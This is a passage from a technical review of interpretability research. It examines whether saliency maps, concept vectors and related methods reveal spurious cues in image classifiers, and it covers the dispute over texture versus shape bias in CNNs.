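The metrics compare scores because a method that gave every pixel a zero would pass a test that only penalized high scores on an irrelevant dog. On BAM, that method gets an MCS of zero, because $0 - 0 = 0$, and an IDR of 0%, because zero is never less than zero. Its IIR is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. A method that gave every pixel 0.5 would also get zero on MCS and IDR, but its IIR would be 100%. IIR can detect when a method highlights a patch that doesn't affect the model's prediction, but a high IIR is weak evidence for a method unless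 it also shows contrast on MCS or IDR.

IDR has a different loophole. A method that always gave animals low importance would score very well on it, regardless of which features the network used. That method would score badly on MCS, because it would also give the dog low importance when explaining the object network.

### Results for BAM

In 2019, Yang and Kim found that TCAV had the highest contrast between the object and scene networks, closely followed by Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, came next. TCAV and Grad-CAM also did best on the graded training sets, in which a dog appears in one to ten of the ten scene classes. Their contrast scores closely followed the drop in accuracy from removing the dog. The other methods' scores changed much less.

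Guided Backprop changed least, and the edges of the dog remained visible however little the dog mattered. This strengthens the case against it, because all these networks were trained, so the objections about random weights don't apply. Yona and Greenfeld's success with digits and shapes shows that the method can work on very simple images, but BAM's photographs are closer to the images people would want to use it on.

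Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest IDR (random regions score about 50%) and also did best on IIR. Most of the other methods gave much more weight to the patch in over 80% of the images, although the patch had almost no effect on the output. Gradient × input and integrated gradients are especially prone to this because they multiply by the input, which includes anything visible in the photograph. TCAV has no IDR or IIR because it scores whole classes rather than regions of an image.

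The rankings therefore depend on the metric. The plain gradient did well on IDR and IIR but had a low MCS, possibly because of the scaling. If a map has a few very bright pixels and many dark ones, its average score in any region is small, and so is the largest possible difference between two networks. A smooth Grad-CAM map, by contrast, can cover a whole dog with high scores. Comparing TCAV's MCS with those of saliency maps is even harder, because TCAV's score is a share of images rather than an average over pixels.

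TCAV's high contrast is also consistent with its false positives for coloured bars. If a method overrates a concept by 0.3 in both networks, subtracting one score from the other cancels the error. MCS shows that TCAV responds to a change in importance, but not that its score is neutral when the concept has no effect.

A correct method might not get a perfect score on the other two metrics either. In some images, removing the object left the scene network's confidence roughly unchanged. The object may matter at least as much in those images as the scenery behind it, but IDR still counts it as an error when a method scores the object equal to or higher than that scenery.

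Yang and Kim kept only positive scores when measuring IIR, which can create false positives. Suppose one half of the patch raises a logit by 2 and the other half lowers it by 2. The patch as a whole has no effect, but a correct map would give its halves scores of opposite sign. If the negative scores are removed, the map highlights only the positive half, and the patch counts as a false positive. Discarding the signs may therefore explain some of the failures in over 80% of the images. It also made integrated gradients look insensitive to random weights.

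## Detecting a bias that the user does not know about

Adebayo and colleagues begin their 2022 study of planted cues with the case of an engineer who receives a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. A hospital wants to use the network. Nobody has told the engineer that it relies on a hospital tag in the images, and they ask whether explanations would help her discover the problem.

Most tests of explanations start with a concept that the experimenter has already named, but the engineer doesn't have one. TCAV gives a score for "hospital tag" only if she thinks of collecting pictures of tags. A saliency map can highlight the tag only if she looks at an X-ray that has one and asks for the map of the class that appeared with the tag in training. If her test images come from a hospital that doesn't tag its X-rays, no map will show her the tag. Even if a map does highlight it, she still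 has to recognise it as a fault.

### Four combinations of model and image

Adebayo and colleagues compared "spurious models", which usually switch to the cue's class when the cue appears, with "normal models", which hardly react to it. They explained the predictions of both for images with and without the cue:

| | Image without the cue | Image with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | A: shows legitimate evidence | B: should ignore the cue |
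| Spurious model | C: may be all that the user ever sees | D: should show the cue |

Let $E_A$ to $E_D$ be the explanations in the four cells, $m$ a map that highlights only the cue, and $S$ a measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues define three measures:

- The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) is $S(E_D, m)$. It is high if the method highlights the cue when the model uses it and the image contains it.
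- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) is $S(E_C, E_A)$. It compares the two models on clean images.
- The false alarm measure (FAM) is $S(E_B, E_D)$. It is high if the normal model's explanation of an image with the cue looks like the spurious model's. A variant, FAM-GT, is $S(E_B, m)$, which is high if the method highlights a cue that the model ignores.

A good method should have a high K-SSD and low values on the others. Despite its name, a high "cause for concern" measure (CCM) means that the user sees no cause for concern. For example, CCM is close to 1 if the tag-reading network and a sound network both produce maps that highlight the gap between the bones in a clean knee X-ray. The engineer has only the tag-reading network's map, and it looks like what she would expect from a sound network.

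### How to compare two explanations

For saliency maps, the similarity measure is SSIM, which compares two pictures patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They justify this scale on the grounds that two pictures of random noise score below 0.00023, and even natural images score below 0.005.

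For TCAV on the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors examine to judge a child's age: three sets of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. The researchers trained the CAVs 100 times and compared the concept scores of two models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_t \big|F_1(t) - F_2(t)\big|,$$

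where $F_1(t)$ and $F_2(t)$ are the shares of scores at or below $t$. If the gap is too large to be due to chance at the 5% level, the explanations count as different.

The third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if training had given more weight to a training image. Influence is hard to estimate for a deep network, so the researchers estimated it for a linear model trained to imitate the network. For each test image, they calculated what share of the most influential training images belonged to the test image's true class. They compared these shares between models with the same statistical test.

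For explanations based on concepts or training images, Adebayo and colleagues count two explanations as similar when a statistical test finds no significant difference between them. This is weak evidence of similarity, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference.

### Results for the tag, the stripes and the blur

The table gives the average SSIM values for the hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag: K-SSD | Tag: CCM | Tag: FAM | Tag: FAM-GT | Blur: K-SSD | Blur: CCM | Blur: FAM |
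|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

When the tag is in the image and the network uses it, all four methods highlight it fairly well. Guided Backprop does best, with a K-SSD of 0.81 for hands, 0.76 for knees and 0.88 for dogs.

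But the methods also highlight the tag when the network ignores it, so a highlighted tag is informative only if K-SSD is much higher than FAM-GT. For hands, the difference is between 0.09 and 0.21. For knees, it is only 0.01 with SmoothGrad. For dogs, it is −0.05 with the plain gradient, which means the gradient matched the tag slightly better when the network did not use it. A bright tag in the map is therefore a reason to test the network with and without the tag, but it doesn't establish that the network relies on it.

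Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for the stripes. In an appendix table for the hand X-rays, agreement with the correct map is 0.78 for the gradient, 0.68 for SmoothGrad, 0.59 for integrated gradients and 0.89 for Guided Backprop. The paper doesn't define the label on these scores, but it seems to mean K-SSD.

The blur results are much worse, with a K-SSD of at most 0.21 for hands and 0.35 for any dataset. There are several likely reasons. A tag has sharp edges, which gradient-based maps tend to highlight anyway, while blurring removes edges from the background. Much of the background in a hand X-ray is also nearly black, and integrated gradients gives dark pixels low scores however much the network relies on them. Finally, a user who saw a highlighted background would probably suspect its contents before its sharpness.

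This result is less certain than it looks. The appendix tables for blur and stripes use the same undefined label, and the blur table gives values from 0.49 to 0.92. If the label means K-SSD, these values contradict the ones above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. When they compared only the clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models for any of the three cues. An engineer who tested only the finger joints and the wrist would therefore find no sign of the tag. TCAV also gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, which is surprising given its record with aprons and coloured bars. This may be because the normal models had presumably trained on images without tags, so there was no correlation between tag and class to cause false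 alarms.

The ranking of training images could even lead an analyst to prefer the spurious model. If a pre-puberty X-ray has a tag, that model's most influential training images are mostly other tagged X-rays. Those all belong to the pre-puberty class, so the share of top-ranked images from the correct class rises, and an analyst might take this as a sign of quality. To notice the problem, someone has to choose a tagged test image and see that the top-ranked training images have tags too.

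### Why clean images give little warning

A high CCM can be a correct result. Suppose the knee network uses the tag when there is one and the bones when there isn't. A perfect map of a clean X-ray would highlight the bones, just like the map for a normal network. The tag has no effect on that prediction, unless the network treats its absence as evidence for another class. A better saliency method would not reveal the tag's influence in such an image, so the user would need to examine an X-ray that has the tag.

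The measured CCM values are high only for Guided Backprop. For the tag, the other three methods score between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three datasets, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. Taken literally, these scores mean that the spurious and normal models' maps of clean images look quite different. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps do not alert the user.

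The conclusion could still be right, but the paper doesn't report the baseline needed to support it, the similarity between the maps of two normal networks. Networks with different random starting weights can have different gradient maps even if they do the same job. If two normal networks also score about 0.37, the spurious network's maps are no more unusual than any other network's. If they score 0.80, a CCM of 0.37 is a clear sign that something has changed, although a user with only one network still couldn't make the comparison. The researchers trained five networks of each kind, so they could have measured this baseline.

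The comparison of FAM with CCM has a similar problem. FAM is usually higher, and the researchers infer that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to give a useful warning on clean images. But FAM compares two maps of an image with a visible tag. If both maps trace the tag's outline, that alone will make them look more alike.

### Is structural similarity a fair measure?

SSIM averages over the whole image, so it can miss a small difference that a person would notice. Suppose the tag-reading network's map highlights the empty corner where the tag usually is, and the corner covers 2% of the X-ray. If the two maps have no similarity in that corner and are identical elsewhere, SSIM is 0.98. On the researchers' scale, this is very high similarity and no cause for concern, but a bright spot in an empty corner might well make the engineer suspicious. SSIM can also register a difference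 that a person would miss, because two grainy maps can look the same and still differ in almost every pixel.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested the measures on artificial explanations whose quality they knew. They imagined a network that relies on a stripe to tell hearts from ovals, and drew the maps that a perfect method would produce. These maps highlight the stripe or, if an image belongs to the stripe's class but has no stripe, the place where the stripe would be. The researchers also made useless maps from pure noise.

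| Artificial maps | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The measures barely separate a perfect method from a useless one. The values for noise are also very different from the 0.00023 that Adebayo and colleagues found for random pictures. The scale of the scores may explain this. In the earlier example of two maps of unrelated noise, both variances were 0.04 and the SSIM factor was 0.01. Dividing every score in both maps by 100 doesn't change the pattern, but it lowers the variances to 0.000004. The constant $C$, 0.0009, is then much larger than the variances, and the factor rises to 0.99.

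SSIM values from different studies are comparable only if the researchers scaled their maps in the same way. Within one study, SSIM can still show that one pair of maps is more alike than another, but researchers need reference values from two normal networks and from random maps.

### Can a classifier tell the explanations apart?

Cardozo and colleagues replace similarity with a prediction task. If explanations contain any sign that a network relies on a cue, a second classifier should be able to learn to recognise it:

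1. The experimenters train 100 spurious and 100 normal networks from different random starting weights.
2. They use 70 networks of each kind to explain images that were not in the networks' training data. A classifier learns to tell from each explanation which kind of network it came from.
3. They test this classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

The explainer divergence score (EDS) is the classifier's accuracy in the last step. The score is 50% if the classifier is guessing and 100% if it is always right. It doesn't depend on the type of explanation, so it can be used to compare saliency maps, training examples and concepts on one scale.

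The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of explanation, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{spurious}}, P_{\text{normal}}).$$

$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of explanations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The trained classifiers were rarely good enough for their loss to estimate the divergence reliably, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead. Accuracy worked as intended on the artificial maps, where it was 82% for the perfect maps and 51% for noise.

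They then tested real methods on two image datasets of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The methods were integrated gradients, a ranking of influential training images, and a technique that reads concepts from the network's activations. The table shows accuracy on clean images, first for the class that had the cue in training and then for the other classes.

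| Data and cue | Saliency maps | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 83.7% / 59.0% | 93.7% / 86.0% | 64.5% / 57.8% |
| dSprites, stripe | 90.1% / 68.9% | 89.2% / 82.9% | 61.8% / 59.6% |
| dSprites, noise | 85.7% / 61.0% | 88.4% / 70.7% | 65.0% / 65.2% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% / 100% | 81.7% / 61.5% | 53.2% / 56.2% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.3% / 99.7% | 92.2% / 84.4% | 65.3% / 63.6% |
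| 3dshapes, noise | 100% / 98.4% | 90.8% / 64.5% | 60.0% / 56.6% |

All but one of these figures exceed 50% by more than the reported margin of error of about four points. For 3dshapes, a saliency map of a clean image from an unrelated class was almost always enough to identify the kind of network, although a person sees nothing obvious in the maps.

These results contradict the earlier study only if it is read as claiming that explanations of clean images contain no trace of the cue. Its practical conclusion still stands, because the classifier has a much easier task than the engineer. The classifier learns from 140 networks that the experimenters have labelled as spurious or normal, and every spurious one relies on the same cue, whereas the engineer has one network and no labels. To train such a classifier for the hospital tag, she would first have to think of the tag and then train dozens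 of networks that rely on it. Once she had thought of the tag, she could instead paste it onto a few X-rays and see whether the predictions change.

The experiment trains and tests the classifier on the same cue. A classifier trained on many different cues might recognise one it has never seen, which would be much closer to the engineer's problem.

It is also unclear what the classifier recognises. Spurious networks train on altered images and have an easy shortcut for one class, so they might have larger or smaller gradients in general. The classifier could then identify them from the overall brightness of a map, without any information about the cue. A useful control would be networks trained with the same square on a random half of the images in every class, which would give them no reason to use it. If the classifier could tell these networks from normal ones, part of its success would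 be unrelated to bias.

### Searching for cues with gradient probes

To detect an unknown bias, a method must find candidate cues that the user has not specified. One early approach, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts for TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether ACE's segmentation step could isolate the cues they used. It separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

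In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for candidate biases in a network's mistakes. One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a network can learn to use the background to classify the bird. If it then mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the missing feature is probably the water, since the bird is in the picture.

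The method needs images with class labels, but it does not need labels for the background. For each class, it takes the images that the network assigns to that class, cuts them into patches, and collects the patches' activations in a matrix $A$. It approximates $A$ by a product $UW^\top$, where $U$ and $W$ have no negative entries. The columns of $W$ are the candidate concepts, ten per class here, and $U$ gives the strength of each concept in each patch.

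Next, the method takes each misclassified image and moves its activations $a$ in the direction that corrects the mistake,

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L,$$

where $L$ is the loss for the correct label and $d$ is the step size. The network's weights stay the same. The method records which concepts this step switches on or off and gives concept $k$ of class $y$ the score

$$S_{y,k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E^{\mathrm{FN}}_{y,k} + E^{\mathrm{FP}}_{y,k}\big).$$

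$E^{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the share of missed images of the class in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which the step switches the concept off. $E^{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the reverse for images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. If the step adds "sea" to 70% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 50% of the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.60. Vitry and colleagues flag every concept above 0.55.

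One test of whether the flagged concepts matter is to remove them from the activations and measure accuracy in the worst group, which for Waterbirds is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Removing them raised that accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. The flagged concepts mostly showed vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds, so a person could recognise the problem from the example patches.

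The improvement leaves much of the bias in place. Methods that retrain the network with labels for the background reach 87% to 93%, although those figures come from a larger network. The researchers also used knowledge of the cue to set up the search. They chose the threshold of 0.55 by using outlines of the birds to check which concepts showed background.

The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. It is fairer in this respect because it reused the Waterbirds settings. The network had to recognise blond hair, and gender was the known cue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing random concepts gave 45.4%, but with a standard error of 17.9 points, so the comparison is inconclusive. None of the concepts matched gender closely. They showed features such as hair length, lips and eye make-up, and a user would have to work out what these have in common.

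Vitry and colleagues tested networks without the cue only on coloured handwritten digits. When colour carried no information about the digit, no concept scored above 0.7, and they conclude that the method doesn't invent biases. But at their threshold of 0.55, it still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per network, depending on the images used for the search. Removing those concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, so an engineer who trusted the list would have made a sound network worse. A threshold of 0.7 would have prevented this, but she would have no labelled cue to help her choose that threshold.

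The search also requires that the network make enough mistakes to analyse and that the cue appear in some of the images. If every pre-puberty X-ray in the engineer's collection has a tag and no other X-ray does, the network will make few mistakes, and few of those will involve the tag. If no image has a tag, the method has no patches to form the concept from.

### Looking in the training images

Even if the engineer has no tagged test images, some training images must have tags. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore draw the saliency map on a training image. In their example, a network learned to tell sheep from cows using training photographs in which the sheep had a red square in the corner. It then misclassified many sheep without the square as cows. For one of these test images, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which did not help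 explain the error.

Their method first looks for training images that affect the prediction. For a training image $x$ and a test image $x'$, it compares how the two would change the network's weights $\theta$:

$$G(x, x') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x),\, \nabla_\theta L(x')\big).$$

A training step on $x$ also reduces the loss on $x'$ if the cosine is positive, and increases it if the cosine is negative. The method calculates $\nabla_x G$, which measures how much each pixel of the training image affects this score. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

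To check the maps, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring pixels of a training image, trained the network on the result for one step and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the top 20% of the pixels, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The maps therefore locate pixels that matter for learning.

Discovering a bias would often be harder than in the sheep example. Even without an explanation method, anyone who browsed the training photographs would notice the red squares on the sheep. The map adds evidence that the network uses the square, which browsing can't provide. A slight blur would be a harder test, because the user might see a highlighted background in the training image and still not know what was wrong with it. The engineer also needs access to the training images, which a hospital that buys a finished network may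 not have.

In a larger experiment, Bacha and George trained networks with a coloured square on 0% to 100% of the dog photographs. They then explained the networks' predictions for ships with the same square, so the experiment tests a known cue. As more dogs had the square, the networks relied on it more, and a larger share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. Bacha and George give no false-alarm rate, and their only network without the cue is a weak control because its training images contain no squares for the method to highlight. Putting the square on equal shares of dogs, ships and cars would show whether the method highlights a visible square that does not help predict the class.

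### Sorting many explanations at once

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compare ways of correcting biased networks when data are scarce and a spurious cue is strongly tied to the class. They point out that a few sensible heatmaps can't show that a network is unbiased, because the images behind them may not contain the cue. A user who doesn't know how common the cue is would have to inspect many heatmaps.

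Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method from 2019, reduces this work by sorting the maps into groups. It calculates the similarity between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for example as

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and then looks for clusters. In one demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clusters, one in which the network relied on colour and one in which it relied on shape. A person can look at a few examples from each cluster and decide whether the strategy is legitimate.

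Several correction methods need to know which images contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender ran them once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They found that SpRAy works poorly when features are complex or when groups are severely imbalanced. If only three images in a class lack the cue, for example, they are unlikely to form a visible cluster. Imbalance also makes it hard to choose settings for the correction methods, because the validation images contain too few exceptions to show which setting works.

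The most consistently effective correction was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which doesn't need these labels. It generates counterfactual explanations and adds them to the training data to break the link between cue and class. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be valuable. The study uses deliberately biased versions of each dataset, which is suitable for comparing corrections. It isn't meant to measure how often a method reports a cue in a network that has none.

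Counterfactual explanations have an advantage for the engineer because they can add features that an image lacks. She could start with an untagged knee X-ray and ask for a small change that raises its arthritis grade. If the network relies on tags, the search might add one, much as an earlier search added a beard to change a prediction from "blond" to "non-blond". But someone would still need to train the image generator on X-rays with tags so that it could produce them.

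## Measuring a model's general preferences, such as texture over shape

The claim that image networks prefer texture to shape covers thousands of photographs and often many networks, whereas the engineer with the arthritis network wants to find one fault in one model. A few images in which texture decides the output therefore don't establish the claim. It also compares two features, and a network that responds to texture may respond to shape even more, so a scientist has to measure the size and direction of both effects on the same scale.

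### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known test uses images in which texture and shape conflict. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures from 16 categories, such as cats, cars and bottles. The texture pictures showed skin or fur for animals and, for many man-made objects, many of the same object together, such as rows of bottles. The researchers used only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

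They then combined the pictures using style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made five cue-conflict images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture, 1,280 in all. In 80 of them, the shape and texture came from the same category, which leaves 1,200 images with a real conflict.

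If $N_s$ is the number of images that a network assigns to the category of the shape and $N_t$ the number that it assigns to the category of the texture, its shape bias is

$$B = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_t}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all of them convolutional (built from small filters that slide over the image), scored much lower, at 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Even people told to ignore the shape and choose the texture showed a substantial shape bias.

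Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on photographs redrawn in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for telling the classes apart. This network's shape bias was 81%. They concluded that the preference for texture came from the usual training photographs and not from the network's design.

### What the ratio hides

The shape bias leaves out every image that a network assigns to some third category. Suppose three networks classify the 1,200 images like this:

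| Network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 720 | 240 | 25% |
| B | 24 | 72 | 1,104 | 25% |
| C | 240 | 240 | 720 | 50% |

A and B have the same shape bias, although B recognises almost nothing. B's value is based on only 96 images, so its margin of error is about 9 percentage points even if the images are independent. C has a much higher shape bias than A only because it recognises fewer textures, as both recognise exactly the same number of shapes.

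Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that many of their images seemed hard for both people and networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a range of convolutional networks correctly identified the shape or texture in cue-conflict images. When the networks could choose among all their classes, they got the shape right in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so three quarters of their answers matched neither. When they could choose only from a preselected set of classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images.

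Networks like C occur in practice. Engineers often store a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which makes the network less accurate. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that this appeared to increase the preference for shape on cue-conflict images, but their own test showed that the networks were getting worse at recognising both shape and texture.

That test uses separate images for shape and texture. Ten of its classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. Each feature gets its own sensitivity score,

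$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class among the network's outputs for image $i$. An image adds 1 to the sum if the correct class comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. Dividing the texture score by the sum of both scores gives a preference for texture. For a standard ResNet-50 this was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

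The 0.49 depends on the choice of classes, and ten harder textures would have lowered it, so it doesn't show that the network has no preference. The check on the benchmark is also rather weak. Kim, Lee and colleagues confirmed that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the measured preference for shape, but this shows only that the benchmark agrees with expectations. The two separate scores are the more useful part of the proposal, since they would distinguish A from B and C at once.

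### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to putting texture and shape in conflict at all. A network may classify a cue-conflict image by its texture because the texture is more conspicuous there, yet not need texture to classify an ordinary photograph. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background and carries over colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of the objects' silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

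There is good evidence that the background affects measured shape bias. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background, while keeping it on the object, consistently and substantially raised shape bias across 86 networks. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias when they used texture-filled silhouettes on a white background, although they considered those images harder to interpret.

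Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy is left. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and four edits:

- To suppress texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that largely preserves edges.
- To suppress global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To suppress local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6×6 grid.
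- To suppress colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each edit.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
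| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, accuracy fell more without local shape than without texture for 88% of the classes. Zebras were among the exceptions, because the network relied unusually little on local shape to recognize them.

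Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count rows of bottles as texture, and they claimed that networks use local textures instead of an object's global shape. Burgert and colleagues would call much of that texture local shape. If we compare only global shape with texture, the basic ResNet-50 lost 17% of its accuracy in one case and 20% in the other, which hardly favours shape.

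The human results show that the two tests also measure different things. People chose the shape in nearly every conflict, yet scrambling the global shape reduced their accuracy by only 3.5%, evidently because they can recognise a cat from its pieces. A loss of accuracy shows how much a classifier depends on a feature when the others are still there, so features that can substitute for each other will all look unimportant. A conflict shows which feature determines the answer when two point to different classes. A network can therefore favour texture in conflicts but lose little accuracy when texture is removed.

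Comparing the losses can also mislead because one edit may do more damage than another. Suppose shuffling removes 70% of the information that distinguishes the categories and smoothing removes 20%. The network would probably lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it used both features equally. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* by comparing the edits at strengths that reduced the separation between categories by similar amounts. They used blur to suppress texture and a grid distortion to suppress shape. With the edits matched, the networks relied more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what the unmatched edits suggested.

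The re-tests have therefore made the texture claim much less secure, but they have not overturned it. The result depends on how the experimenter defines texture, which edits they use and how strong those edits are. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the two edits they tested.

The evidence that training affects these preferences is stronger, because both kinds of test show it. With the same ResNet-50 design, training on the redrawn photographs raised shape bias from 22% to 81%, and a modern training recipe raised the accuracy that remained without local shape from 28% to 62%. Preferences also vary with the subject matter of the images. Burgert and colleagues found that, compared with networks for everyday photographs, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A preference measured on everyday photographs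 may therefore not apply to other kinds of images, such as X-rays.

Many researchers still use the original ratio. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports it as the median over categories, which at least keeps a few unusual categories from dominating the result.

### Concept vectors on GoogLeNet

Editing thousands of images is laborious, so an interpretability method that found general preferences without edits would save work. Pfau and colleagues tried to do this with RCAV by repeating two experiments from the original TCAV paper. The experiments tested how colours and textures affect GoogLeNet's classes, including whether zigzags matter for zebras. Pfau and colleagues calculated the class score $S$ at several layers and ran their permutation test on it.

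TCAV's own test again found every concept significant, while RCAV found only some of the results significant. For six of the seven concepts, $S$ had the same sign at all the layers. Any general claim requires at least this consistency, since "zigzags raise the zebra output" would mean little if the effect reversed from one layer to the next.

However, nobody knows which concepts GoogLeNet actually uses. Pfau and colleagues ran these experiments to show that their stricter test does not miss real effects, but they acknowledge that it remains open whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras. If a concept is not significant at some layer, the test may have missed it, or the concept may not matter there. The results match what people expect of GoogLeNet, but this does not show that they are accurate.

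The consistent signs would also be more convincing with a control. A meaningless vector might also keep its sign across all five layers, because the layers are not independent. If they were, all five signs would agree by chance only once in 16 times. An experimenter could test this by training vectors on the same shuffled labels at every layer and counting how often their signs agree.

$S$ is also a poor measure of how much a concept matters. Pfau and colleagues found that its absolute value grows towards the network's output, as the remaining layers come closer to a linear head, where even a random direction gets an extreme score. A high score at a late layer therefore doesn't show that a concept has a strong effect. Two concepts are also hard to compare, because a step of length 10 along a "striped" vector may correspond to a much larger visible change than the same step along a "round"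 vector. This is the same problem as unmatched edits, but inside the network.

### Visual concept ranking

Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, went further and tested their method against measured effects. Visual concept ranking (VCR) is for models that take images and text and respond in text. It can test up to 20,000 words as concepts without anyone having to collect pictures for them:

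1. A network trained on images and captions rates how well each word matches each image in a collection.
2. For each word, a linear regression predicts these ratings from the activations of the model under study. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, are the word's CAV, $v_k$.
3. The word's score is the average slope of the model's output along the CAV, $$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k ,$$ where $a_i$ are the activations for image $i$ and $S$ is now the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant".
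4. The analyst repeats this on random resamples of the images, and a t-test checks whether the average score differs from zero.

Unlike TCAV's score, $\psi_k$ keeps the size of the slopes as well as their signs. But the significance test has the same weakness as TCAV's t-test, so almost any word could pass with enough resamples.

To obtain known answers, Janizek and colleagues drew simple pictures with eight pairs of features: red or green, square or circle, striped or solid, empty or filled, horizontal or vertical, one object or many, left or right, and top or bottom. They fine-tuned the model OpenFlamingo-4B to label the pictures "positive" or "negative", and set the correlation between a feature and the label at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained ten models for each pair and correlation, 400 in total, and the two features per model gave 800 comparisons.

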